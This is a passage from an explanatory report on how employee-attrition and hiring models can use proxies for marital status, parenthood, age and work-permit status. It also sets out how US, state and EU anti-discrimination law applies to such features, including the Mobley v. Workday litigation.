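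Columns can also reveal a protected characteristic in combination even when none does so alone. For example, in a group of 100 women and 100 men, half of each sex might work part time and half of each sex might have children, so neither column alone gives any clue to sex. But if 80 of the women either work part time and have children or work full time and have none, while 80 of the men show the opposite pattern, someone who knows both facts can guess sex correctly 80% of the time. A plain logistic regression would miss this pattern, so the employer should also try a tree-based model as the second model, especially if the model under test is tree-based.

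### Checking whether the model uses the proxy

A high value shows that the features contain the protected information, but not that the attrition model uses it. For example, graduation year may reveal age very well but have no weight in the finished model. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson, Ko and colleagues, 2017) applies the term "proxy use" only when some part of the model's calculation is closely associated with the protected trait and changing that part changes the output.

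An employer can check the second condition by shuffling a suspected proxy among employees and comparing each group's average score before and after. For example, if shuffling the part-time column changes women's average from 24% to 21% and men's from 18% to 20%, that column accounted for five points of the original six-point gap. Related columns need shuffling together, for the reason given for importance scores.

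The same feature can also push scores in different directions for women and men. To test for this, an analyst adds a product term to a logistic regression:

z = a + b × children + c × woman + d × (children × woman)

"Woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men, so each child adds b to a man's total and b + d to a woman's. If a = −2, b = −0.2, c = 0 and d = 0.7, a man or woman without children has a 12% predicted chance of leaving. With two children, the man's chance falls to 8% and the woman's rises to 27%. Fitting the equation to actual resignations shows whether the records contain such a difference.

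To test whether a finished model treats mothers differently from fathers, the employer can change the number of children from zero to two in every record and average the change in score separately for women and men. This is worth doing even if sex is not an input, because a model that uses part-time status and job title may still treat the two groups differently.

### Stock options as a stand-in for being single

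The strongest proxy for marital status in the IBM file is stock option level, which looks like ordinary pay data and runs from 0 (none) to 3. Karimi and Viliyani (2024), in *Employee Turnover Analysis Using Machine Learning Algorithms*, describe single employees' stock as almost zero. In the 20 records printed in *Interactive Data Profiling of Task 3*, all seven single employees are at level 0, compared with three of the other 13.

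The profile lists an association of 0.58 between the two columns, without the name of the measure. The measure is probably Cramér's V with a standard correction for chance, because applying that to the file's counts of leavers gives 0.173, the profile's figure for marital status and leaving.

The example below assumes that all 470 single employees are at level 0, which this evidence doesn't prove. The row and column totals are published figures, and the other cells follow from the assumption.

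| | No stock options | Some stock options | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 470 | 0 | 470 |
| Married or divorced | 161 | 839 | 1,000 |
| Total | 631 | 839 | 1,470 |

If the assumption holds, V for the full table of three marital statuses and four option levels must be at least 0.56. The reported 0.58 is consistent with this, but other tables could give the same value.

With these counts, no employee with stock options is single, while 74% of those without options are. Guessing that everyone without options is single and everyone else is not would be right for 1,309 of the 1,470 employees (89%), compared with 68% for guessing that nobody is single. Cramér's V for the two-by-two table is 0.79, and knowing whether employees have options removes 61% of the uncertainty about who is single. Predicting who is single from this feature alone gives an AUC of 0.92.

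Suppose an employer's model uses only marital status. It gives single employees a 25.5% chance of leaving and everyone else 11.7%, the actual rates in the file. The employer then replaces marital status with stock options. If options make no difference to whether married and divorced employees leave, about 19 of the 161 without options would have left. Adding the 120 single employees who left makes 139 of the 631 employees without options, so the new model gives that whole group a 22.0% chance of leaving.

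| | Score with marital status | Score after its deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 25.5% | 22.0% |
| Married or divorced, no options | 11.7% | 22.0% |
| Married or divorced, some options | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Deleting marital status shrinks the gap between the average scores of single and other employees from 13.8 to 8.6 points, so more than 60% of it remains. If managers get a list of everyone who scores above 20%, the deletion only makes the list longer. All 470 single employees stay on it, and 161 married or divorced colleagues are added because they also have no stock options.

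*Exploratory Data Analysis* found the highest leaving rate among staff without stock options and suggests that equity may help to keep people. A lack of options may make people leave, but if three quarters of the staff without them are single, the pattern may instead reflect marital status. The only useful comparison is among married and divorced employees, since only some of them have options. None of the single employees has options, so the records can't show whether options would keep them.

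A real company with these figures would also have to explain why it gave part of its pay only to people who are or have been married. IBM invented this pattern, but researchers use the file to study fairness. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of such data, lists work on generating fair data among the file's uses.

### How employers read marriage and children

Proxy tests show what information a model has, but not how managers used that information in the decisions the model learns from. Experimenters study this by sending out matched applications that differ only in family details, or by showing them to people.

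In *Getting a Job* (2007), Correll, Benard and Paik paid 192 students in the United States to assess pairs of applicants for a marketing post. The applicants in each pair were equally qualified and of the same sex and race, but only one was a parent. That person's application mentioned details such as a role in a parent-teacher association.

| | Recommended for hiring | Recommended starting salary |
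|---|---|---|
| Mothers | 47% | $137,000 |
| Women without children | 84% | $148,000 |
| Fathers | 73% | $150,000 |
| Men without children | 62% | $144,000 |

The students also rated mothers as less competent and less committed than women without children. Because students are not recruiters, the researchers also sent similar pairs of applications to 638 employers. Employers called back 6.6% of the women without children and 3.1% of the mothers. They called back 5.0% of the fathers and 2.8% of the men without children, but that difference could be due to chance.

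Pooling women and men hides most of the difference, as it did with the hypothetical model that flagged mothers more often than fathers. The pooled callback rate is about 4.1% for parents and 4.7% for everyone else. But the counts are small, with only 31 callbacks to women in total.

Becker, Fernandes and Weichselbaumer (2019), in *Discrimination in hiring based on potential and realized fertility*, tested whether employers respond to the children a woman might have as well as those she already has. They sent about 9,000 applications to employers in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, varying the applicant's marital status and the age of any children. For part-time jobs, married women without children did worse than single women without children, and married women with older children did best.

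The researchers suggest that employers expect a married woman without children to become pregnant soon, but think a mother of older children has probably finished having them. They found no such pattern for full-time jobs, perhaps because a woman who applies for one signals that she has arranged childcare. Employers in this experiment seem to have treated marriage as a sign of a future pregnancy. A model trained on their decisions could learn to do the same, but only for some women and some jobs, and a single average weight for "married" would hide this pattern.

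Other experiments differ on how common the penalty is. For *The Motherhood Penalty in Context*, Ishizuka (2021) sent 2,210 applications to employers in six US cities and found discrimination against mothers in both low-wage service jobs and professional jobs. *Do Hiring Practices Penalize Women and Benefit Men for Having Children?* (Hipp, 2020) found a penalty for mothers but not for fathers in Germany.

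In Sweden, however, *Do Employers Prefer Fathers?* (Bygren, Erlandsson and Gähler, 2017) found no systematic discrimination by sex or parenthood in applications for 2,144 jobs, whether or not the job required high qualifications. Hipp suggests that the type of welfare state may explain the contrast. These results are good reason to suspect past hiring decisions about mothers in the United States and Germany, but they don't show that a particular employer penalised mothers. Employers elsewhere can't assume either that they penalised mothers or that they didn't.

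### How past decisions get into the training labels

A hiring model may learn from biased past decisions. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts how a British medical school in the 1980s trained a program to sort applications on its old admission files. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the staff who made the earlier decisions had discriminated against them. If an employer trains a model on past applicants labelled "called back" or "not called back", mothers whom recruiters rejected for being mothers become examples of unsuitable candidates.

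The route into an attrition model is less direct, as in the earlier example of young mothers who resign after a company passes them over for promotion. The lower pay that students in the American experiment proposed for mothers could have the same effect.

Ceccon and colleagues measured how a model learns bias from its training labels through proxies when the protected characteristic isn't an input. In the Adult data, the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000. They relabelled some of the high-earning women in the training data as low earners but left the test data unchanged. They then compared the shares of high-earning men and high-earning women that the model correctly identified.

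| High-earning women relabelled | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|
| None | 8 points |
| 20% | 21 points |
| 80% | 52 points |

In the Folktables data, where the features reveal much less about ethnicity, relabelling 80% of the employed people in the disadvantaged group raised the gap only from 5 to 8 points, an increase that was not statistically significant. In both datasets, relabelling did less damage as the researchers removed the features most closely related to the protected characteristic. An employer therefore has most reason to worry about past bias when its second model predicts the characteristic well.

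Collecting more records doesn't solve the problem if their labels are biased in the same way. When researchers relabelled 20% of the unmarried high earners in the Adult dataset as low earners, leaving unmarried people out of the training data made the gap between married and unmarried people 13 points smaller. This is a reason to correct the labels rather than to exclude unmarried people from training.

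### Testing the claim that a feature is job-related

An employer may accept that a feature is a proxy for a protected characteristic but argue that it also predicts who leaves for a separate reason. Long commutes tire people of any race, so distance could predict resignations on its own. Parents may leave jobs with unpredictable shifts, and an expired permit can end a job whatever the holder's nationality. These explanations are plausible, but a correlation between the feature and leaving can't establish them, because a feature that was only a proxy would show such a correlation too.

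Two hypothetical companies each have 100 workers from group X and 100 from group Y. At both, 80 of the group X workers and 20 of the group Y workers have a long commute.

| Leaving rate | Long commute | Short commute |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, group X | 30% | 10% |
| Company A, group Y | 30% | 10% |
| Company A, everyone | 30% | 10% |
| Company B, group X | 30% | 30% |
| Company B, group Y | 10% | 10% |
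| Company B, everyone | 26% | 14% |

Distance predicts leaving at both companies. At Company A it does so within each group, so it contains information beyond group membership. At Company B it does not predict leaving within either group. It is predictive overall only because it helps to identify members of group X, who leave more often for some other reason, possibly because of how the company treats them. An employer that never compares people within groups would see a useful feature in both cases.

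Real results usually fall between these extremes, and small groups make them hard to interpret. If only 12 employees in a group have long commutes, one extra resignation raises their leaving rate by about 8 percentage points. The employer then needs several years of records, or has to report that the result is inconclusive.

Another check is to replace the feature with a direct measure of the supposed reason for its effect. If parents are thought to leave because of unpredictable shifts, the employer can record how often it changes each person's rota at short notice. If the model predicts as well with that measure as with the number of children, it doesn't need data on who is a parent. If parents still leave more often than colleagues whose rotas change as often, there may be another job-related reason, or the employer may be treating parents worse in some way that the data don't show.

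The result can depend on which variables the test holds constant. If an employer pays mothers less because they are mothers, comparing them only with other women on the same pay removes the discrimination that the test should find. Holding job level or performance ratings constant can do the same, because both depend on managers' decisions. The employer should run the comparison with and without these columns and explain any large change in the result.

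The hiring experiments leave the same dispute open. In the American experiment, the mothers were as well qualified as the other women. A defender of the employers could still argue that mothers are on average less available for overtime, which the experiment can't test because fictitious applicants never start work. Records of people who were hired can help. If recruiters demanded more of mothers, the mothers they hired should perform better or stay longer than other hires. Even this comparison isn't conclusive, because the average hire in each group may differ from the candidate who only just got the job.

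A feature can predict accurately because it stands in for a protected characteristic. Suppose married women without children take more leave over the following two years because more of them become pregnant. Better data would confirm the pattern, but would also show that the feature works by predicting pregnancy. The accuracy of the prediction does not determine whether an employer may legally act on it.

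If an employer controls the suspected cause, it can run a trial. It could give a randomly chosen half of its teams fixed shifts for a year and compare resignation rates among parents and non-parents in each half. If parents leave more often only in the teams with changing shifts, the shift pattern explains the difference, and the employer can change it without scoring anyone on whether they have children.

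## Checking the features against United States law

No single US statute covers all four features. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on workplace discrimination, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. A separate act covers age, two other provisions concern citizenship, and many states also protect characteristics such as marital status. An employer has to check each feature against these federal laws and the laws of every state where it has staff or applicants.

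A feature can be unlawful even if it predicts accurately. The Los Angeles water department once made women pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund, because women live longer on average. The average was correct, but in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) the Supreme Court held the rule unlawful, since many individual women do not outlive the average man. By the same reasoning, an employer can't raise an employee's attrition score because she is a woman, even if women at that company resign more often.

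Title VII lets an employer treat the sexes differently only where sex is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning something the job requires. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker had barred women from jobs with lead exposure unless they had medical proof of infertility. The Supreme Court rejected the policy and held that the extra cost of employing women was no defence. An employer therefore can't justify rejecting young married women by citing the expected cost of replacing them if they become pregnant.

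### Marital status and children

Title VII does not list marital status, so a private employer doesn't break the law merely by marking down single applicants of both sexes equally. It can break the law by counting marriage against only one sex. United Air Lines required its stewardesses to be single but let its male staff marry, and in *Sprogis v. United Air Lines* (1971) a federal appeals court held that this was sex discrimination.

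Earlier that year, the Supreme Court had ruled on the treatment of parents in *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971). Ida Phillips applied for a trainee job at the manufacturer Martin Marietta, which told her that it did not accept women with pre-school children, though it employed men with children of that age. Women made up 75 to 80% of the people it hired for the job, so it was not turning women away in general. The Court nevertheless held that an employer can't have one hiring policy for mothers and another for fathers. It sent the case back for evidence on whether family duties interfered more with a mother's work than a father's, which could arguably have justified the rule. Justice Marshall objected to leaving that possibility open, and the Johnson Controls ruling has since left little room for such a justification.

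The Phillips ruling matters for models that combine features. The hypothetical model described earlier flagged mothers more often than fathers, although an audit by sex would find no gap. An employer using it could still be in the same position as Martin Marietta.

How a court would classify such a model depends partly on its inputs. If the inputs include sex and number of children, and the model scores mothers worse than fathers, the employer is applying a different rule to women, and good motives do not excuse this. If the model separates mothers from fathers through job titles and working hours, the employer has no explicit rule about mothers, and a claim of disparate impact (indirect discrimination) fits better. The Supreme Court has not yet ruled on either kind of model.

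State law is often stricter. California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York are among the states that protect marital status itself. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) forbids employers to ask applicants whether they are married, including through software, unless a recognised defence applies. California employers may ask about family duties only if the question relates to specific working conditions of the job.

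A worker in California who claims direct discrimination must show that the characteristic was a substantial motivating factor in the decision, meaning more than trivial but not necessarily the only cause. If changing "single" to "married" would move someone across the employer's cut-off, marital status decides the outcome, and a court would probably find the standard met.

Fewer states specifically protect parents. New York covers "familial status", Alaska covers parenthood, and Illinois has covered family responsibilities since January 2025. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) bars employers from requesting information about family responsibilities or plans for children from applicants or employees unless it relates directly to a genuine requirement of the job. Holding this information to run a health plan doesn't automatically give an employer the right to use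 it in a score.

### Age

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA) protects people aged 40 or over at employers with at least 20 staff. It does not stop an employer from favouring older people. In *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004), the Supreme Court rejected a claim by workers in their forties whose company had kept retiree health cover only for those already 50 or over.

Attrition models tend to rate young people as likely to leave. If an employer rejects the 27-year-old analyst from the first example for that reason, federal age law offers no remedy. But if it denies the 41-year-old colleague a retention bonus because older staff tend to stay, the colleague can bring a federal claim. New York law would also protect the analyst, since it covers people from the age of 18.

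*Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993) partly supports an employer who argues that its model uses length of service instead of age. The company fired Walter Biggins at 62, a few weeks before he would have completed the ten years of service that secured his pension. The Supreme Court held that firing someone to avoid paying a pension breaks pension law but is not in itself age discrimination. Age and length of service are separate because someone under 40 may have spent a whole career at one company while an older colleague has just joined.

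The Court left room for claims about proxies. An employer that targets people with a certain pension status because it assumes they are old may still be discriminating by age. The outcome depends on why the employer used the feature, which is hard to establish when a model keeps any column correlated with resignations. Length of service is obviously connected to leaving a job. Graduation year is harder to defend, because it closely tracks age and has little other use in predicting who will stay. Connecticut bars employers from asking for birth or graduation dates on an initial application form, with exceptions for genuine job requirements and legal duties.

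Using a feature can also violate the ADEA if it unintentionally disadvantages older workers. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court accepted that employees can bring claims of indirect age discrimination. An employer wins, however, if it relied on a "reasonable factor other than age". The Mississippi city had given proportionately larger pay rises to police officers with less than five years' service, most of them younger, to compete with nearby forces. The Court found this reasonable, and the older officers could not win by proposing a fairer method, although they might have under Title VII.

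The employer has to prove this defence. In *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), managers scored staff for redundancy on performance, flexibility and critical skills, with extra points for years of service. Thirty of the 31 people who lost their jobs were at least 40. The Supreme Court ruled that the laboratory had to prove its factors were reasonable. An employer whose model produced such a result would have to explain each influential feature.

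Courts disagree about whether rejected applicants can claim indirect age discrimination under the ADEA. The relevant clause concerns an employer's treatment of "his employees", while the matching clause in Title VII has mentioned applicants since 1972. In *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2016), the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama held that applicants can't use the ADEA clause. The company had told screeners to look for people two or three years out of college and to avoid those with eight to ten years in sales, and they rejected a 49-year-old. The appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin agreed in *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), in which a company limited a job to people with at most seven years' experience and hired a 29-year-old instead of a 58-year-old lawyer.

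The dissenting judges in *Kleber* replied that the clause also protects "any individual" and Congress passed the act largely to help older people find work. A federal trial judge in northern California had already allowed applicants' claims in *Rabin v. PricewaterhouseCoopers* (2017). An employer whose model marks down long experience may therefore face an indirect discrimination claim from applicants in San Francisco but not in Chicago or Miami. Applicants everywhere can sue an employer for rejecting them because of their age, so an age column in a hiring model carries the same risk in all three cities.

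### Work permits and citizenship

Title VII covers national origin but not citizenship. Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living lawfully in Texas, applied to be a seamstress at Farah Manufacturing, which employed only US citizens. In *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled against her. More than 96% of the employees at the company's San Antonio division were of Mexican ancestry, so the rule was not a way of excluding people of Mexican origin. The Court added that a citizenship rule violates Title VII if it has the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin. For example, if most of the applicants who need permits come from India, a model that gives permit holders lower scores could have that effect.

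Since 1986 a separate section of immigration law, 8 U.S.C. 1324b, has banned discrimination by citizenship status in hiring and firing at employers with at least four staff. It protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and recent permanent residents. Permanent residents lose this protection if they do not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. The section does not cover people on temporary work visas, such as the H-1B, or people who came to the country as children and work under the DACA programme.

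Refugees and people with asylum often carry work-authorisation cards with expiry dates, as do some temporary workers, so a "holds a permit" column mixes these groups. An employer may ask whether applicants will need visa sponsorship and may decline to provide it. But a model that deducts points for every permit with an expiry date also marks down refugees, whom section 1324b protects and who need no sponsorship.

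An employer can also break the law by favouring permit holders. If a model predicts that applicants whose permits tie them to one employer will stay longer, and the employer prefers them for that reason, the employer discriminates against US citizens. In 2020 the Justice Department accused Facebook of reserving more than 2,600 jobs for temporary visa holders. Facebook settled in 2021 for up to $14.25 million, so no court ruled on the accusation.

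Section 1324b does not cover pay, promotion or training. Section 1981 is broader because it gives everyone in the country the same right to make and enforce contracts, including employment contracts. It prohibits race discrimination, and in *Anderson v. Conboy* (1998) the federal appeals court for New York held that it also bars private employers from discriminating against non-citizens. The appeals court for Texas had reached the opposite result in 1987, before Congress amended the section. In *Rajaram v. Meta* (2024), the appeals court for California held that US citizens can also sue under it for citizenship discrimination. A claimant has to prove intent, so showing that a neutral feature excludes more non-citizens isn't enough.

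Illinois and California go much further. Illinois has protected "work authorization status" by name since 2021, though employers there need not sponsor anyone. The California Civil Rights Council rules ban discrimination by immigration status unless the employer shows, by clear and convincing evidence, that federal immigration law requires it. An employer can't meet that test with a retention forecast. The ban expressly includes discrimination through automated systems and proxies.

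### The three-step test for an attrition model used on applicants

Title VII has a three-step test for whether a neutral feature discriminates indirectly. The test comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court struck down diploma and test requirements that excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers and had no proven link to the job. Congress wrote the test into the statute in 1991.

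A hypothetical warehouse company built an attrition model for its staff and now uses it to screen job applicants, 200 women and 200 men. It interviews only applicants whose predicted chance of leaving is below 30%. The model's inputs include gaps in employment but not sex.

**First, the applicants show a disadvantage.** The model selects 100 men (50%) and 60 women (30%). The women's rate is 0.6 of the men's, below the four-fifths rule's warning level of 0.8, and with 400 applicants the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The applicants also have to identify the practice that caused the gap, but Title VII lets them challenge the decision-making process as a whole if they can't separate its parts for analysis. The company might argue that the applicants could have tested each feature's effect separately, which is easier in a logistic regression than in a boosted model with hundreds of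 trees.

The company can't defend itself by showing that it later interviewed more generously and hired equal numbers of women and men. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates passed a promotion exam at 68% of the white candidates' rate, but the state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white candidates. The Supreme Court held that the Black candidates who had failed the exam could still sue.

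**In step two, the company shows that the model is job-related and consistent with business necessity.** The federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978) give it a reasonable starting point. They let an employer validate a test against certain outcomes, including length of service, without a full job analysis, provided the employer shows why the outcome matters in that workplace. A company that spends two months training each recruit could probably show this.

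It also needs evidence that the scores predict length of service in this job. Good results from another company may not be enough, as the Mexican platform's models showed. Under the guidelines, employers should also consider bias in the outcome itself, such as resignations caused by the company's treatment of women.

**In step three, the applicants show that a less discriminatory alternative exists and that the company refuses to adopt it.** Suppose their expert removes employment gaps from the model. It now lets through 96 men and 88 women, and identifies 70% of leavers instead of 71%. The company would find it hard to defend the original version. The company could not fix the problem by lowering the cut-off score for women, because Title VII forbids different cut-offs by sex.

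These steps apply only to neutral practices. If the company had given the model a column for sex and used it to lower women's scores, it could not argue business necessity, because Title VII rules out that defence for intentional discrimination.

### What courts have decided about hiring software

The clearest federal case involved direct discrimination. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles job discrimination complaints, sued the online tutoring company iTutorGroup. It alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, rejecting more than 200 qualified applicants in the United States. According to the complaint, one applicant got an interview only after resubmitting the same application with a later date of birth.

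The company denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023 for $365,000, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an article about New York City's audit law, describes the software as AI-powered, but the alleged rule would have needed only to compare dates. An employer checking its systems should therefore include simple filters on application forms as well as predictive models.

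*Mobley v. Workday* raises the harder question of whether a software vendor can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and received no offers. He alleged that the tools discriminated by race, age and disability, according to the law blog Labor and Employment Law Insights. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his intentional discrimination claims but let the indirect discrimination claims go ahead. The judge accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated applicant screening to it.

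On 16 May 2025 the court preliminarily certified a collective action on age, which let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over and invite them to join. The Bloomberg Government article *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this certification as low. Mobley had to sufficiently allege that one policy, the use of Workday's recommendations, affected all these applicants. He did not have to prove that the recommendations disadvantaged older people, and the court did not find that they did.

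Workday then argued that applicants can't claim indirect discrimination under the ADEA. Law360, a legal news service, reported in February 2026 that the foundation of AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, had urged the judge to reject that argument. The age claim was still pending in November. In June, the judge also refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

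More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. The plaintiffs also want the court to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, which Workday says would include millions of applicants. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed those classes and asked the judge to break up the age collective, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports from the court filings. If the judge does break it up, members will have to pursue their age claims individually.

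Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI features scored or ranked most of the people who joined the case. It adds that different companies built the three disputed features and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data that Workday and its customers had to hand over did not include it. That is a serious gap in a case about age, and it shows why an employer should keep applicants' ages for testing even if its model never uses them.

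Another of Workday's arguments is less convincing. The company points out that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not, but most applications end that way with or without AI. It would be more useful to know whether older applicants did worse than equally qualified younger ones where the features were on, and neither side can establish that from statements by people who joined the lawsuit.

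The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. So far the court has decided only which claims can continue and who may receive notice of them. It has not found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### Federal enforcement since April 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against indirect discrimination, including those in Title VII. In September 2025 the EEOC instructed its offices to close pending complaints based only on indirect discrimination. Bloomberg Government notes that the EEOC also deleted guidance on assessing AI tools for adverse impact, which it had cited when supporting Mobley earlier in his case.

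An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants and employees can still bring indirect discrimination claims themselves, after filing a charge with the EEOC and receiving notice of their right to sue. But they lose the help of an agency that can demand an employer's records before a lawsuit begins. This loss matters more for models than for most employment practices, because a rejected applicant seldom knows which features a model uses or how it scored other people.

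The order does not affect claims of direct discrimination, so the EEOC could still bring a case like the one against iTutorGroup. In February 2025, the EEOC announced that it would pursue employers that prefer foreign workers to Americans. The risk of federal enforcement has probably increased for employers whose models favour permit holders because they rarely leave.

### State and city rules on automated tools

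Four states and New York City have rules that mention automated employment tools directly:

| Rule | Applies from | Bias testing | Notice to workers or applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | July 2023 | Independent audit every year | Before use |
| California employment regulations | 1 October 2025 | Not compulsory, but relevant as evidence | None in these regulations |
| Illinois HB 3773 | 1 January 2026 | Not compulsory | When the employer uses AI |
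| Connecticut SB 5 | 1 October 2026; notices for tools deployed from 1 October 2027 | Not compulsory, but a court may consider it | Before the decision |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Decisions from 1 January 2027 | Not compulsory | Before use and after an adverse outcome |

In December 2025 a further executive order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Employers still have to follow those laws unless a court blocks them, because the order does not suspend them.

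**Illinois** makes it a civil rights violation to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal or selection for training. It also forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic. That rule is relevant to commuting distance, the possible proxy for race that Evolv dropped. An Illinois employer that calculates distance from an applicant's zip code will probably have to show that it isn't using the distance as a proxy for a protected characteristic.

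**California** defines a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected one. The regulations set no numerical threshold for "closely", so a proxy test alone can't settle whether a feature qualifies. In the worked example from IBM's data, an employer could hardly deny that stock options were closely correlated with marital status. A weaker link, such as the one between part-time work and sex, would be more open to dispute.

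In California, an employer whose neutral system disadvantages a protected group has to show that the system is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A court can consider as evidence whether the employer tested for bias, how recent and thorough the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. Finding a gap and doing nothing may therefore count against the employer. Employers must also keep data from automated systems for at least four years (California Civil Rights Council, *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination*, 2025).

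**Connecticut** enacted its law on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*. An employer there can't defend itself against a discrimination complaint by pointing out that it used an automated tool. Colorado's act contains almost the same rule, although Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls Connecticut's the strictest employer-liability provision in any state. From October 2027 employers must also tell people which categories of personal data a newly deployed tool will analyse and where the data come from. A company that took family size from its insurance records would have to disclose this, unless it could claim a trade secret or another legal exemption.

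**Colorado** passed a broader AI act in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when a tool materially influences decisions about access to employment or about pay. It would probably cover a model that screens applicants or decides who gets a retention bonus.

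Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, a Colorado employer must explain in plain language the tool's role in the decision and how to request more information. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision and can't simply default to the score. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, but people can still sue for discrimination under existing state law.

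In such a lawsuit, the Colorado act divides responsibility between the employer and the developer according to fault. It also generally voids contract terms that make one of them pay for discrimination caused by the other, so an employer usually can't rely on a vendor's promise to cover damages for discrimination the employer caused.

**New York City** is the only one of the five to require an audit. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. The audit compares selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity. It does not cover age, marital status, parenthood or citizenship, so a model could reject nearly everyone over 50 and still pass. The law also does not cover models that employers use only to award retention bonuses.

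City rules narrow the scope further, covering a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. *Null Compliance* (2024) examined 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools.

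In an audit published in December 2025, the New York state comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The city agreed to most of the recommended changes. Fines under the law can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

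### Legal status of each feature

| Feature | Federal law for private employers | Examples of stricter state law |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status | Not protected in itself; a rule for married women but not married men is sex discrimination | California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York protect it |
| Number of children | Not protected in itself; treating mothers worse than fathers is sex discrimination | New York protects familial status; Illinois protects family responsibilities |
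| Age, 40 or over | Protected, with narrow exceptions | Connecticut limits questions about age on initial applications |
| Age, under 40 | Not protected | New York protects people from 18 |
| Length of service or graduation year | Direct discrimination if the employer uses it to target older people; otherwise employees can claim indirect discrimination, but courts disagree about applicants | Connecticut limits questions about graduation dates on initial applications |
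| Work-permit status | Section 1324b protects refugees and people with asylum but not temporary visa holders; section 1981 may protect all non-citizens; Title VII applies if the effect is discrimination by national origin | Illinois protects work authorization status; California bans discrimination by immigration status unless federal immigration law requires it |
| Commuting distance or zip code | Allowed unless used to discriminate intentionally or it fails the three-step test | Illinois bans zip codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic |

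## Checking the features against European and other law

An employer that moves its attrition model from the United States to the European Union has to check all four features again. The EU's equality directives protect workers of any age from age discrimination, but they don't list marital status or parenthood as protected grounds, and they don't cover most discrimination by nationality. Each member state has to turn the directives into national law, and many have added protections of their own. The EU Court of Justice interprets the directives when a national court asks it to.

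### Age

Directive 2000/78 bans discrimination at work by age, disability, religion or belief, and sexual orientation. It protects people under 40 as well as older workers, so it covers both analysts in the first example. In *Kücükdeveci v Swedex* (2010), a German company dismissed a 28-year-old who had worked there since she was 18. When calculating notice, German law ignored service before the age of 25, so she got the notice due after three years instead of ten. The government argued that young people cope more easily with losing a job. The Court rejected this, partly because the rule shortened the notice of everyone who had started young, however old they were at dismissal.

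An employer may be able to justify direct discrimination by age, which it can hardly ever do for sex. Article 6 of the directive lets member states allow different treatment by age if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, such as employment policy. The article's examples include a maximum hiring age based on the training a job requires or on the need for a reasonable period of work before retirement. A railway that trains its drivers for two years might therefore be able to turn down someone who would retire in the third, but this example wouldn't justify rejecting a 27-year-old.

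Saving money is not enough to justify age discrimination. In *Age Concern England* (2009), the Court held that the aims in Article 6 are aims of social policy, as opposed to one employer's wish to cut costs or compete better. Britain's Supreme Court did accept staff retention as an aim in *Seldon v Clarkson Wright and Jakes* (2012). A law firm made its partners retire at 65, partly so that junior lawyers would stay in the hope of replacing them, and the judges accepted this because it also shared opportunities between generations. An employer that marks down young applicants to save on recruitment can't argue that it is sharing opportunities in this way.

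### Sex, marriage and children

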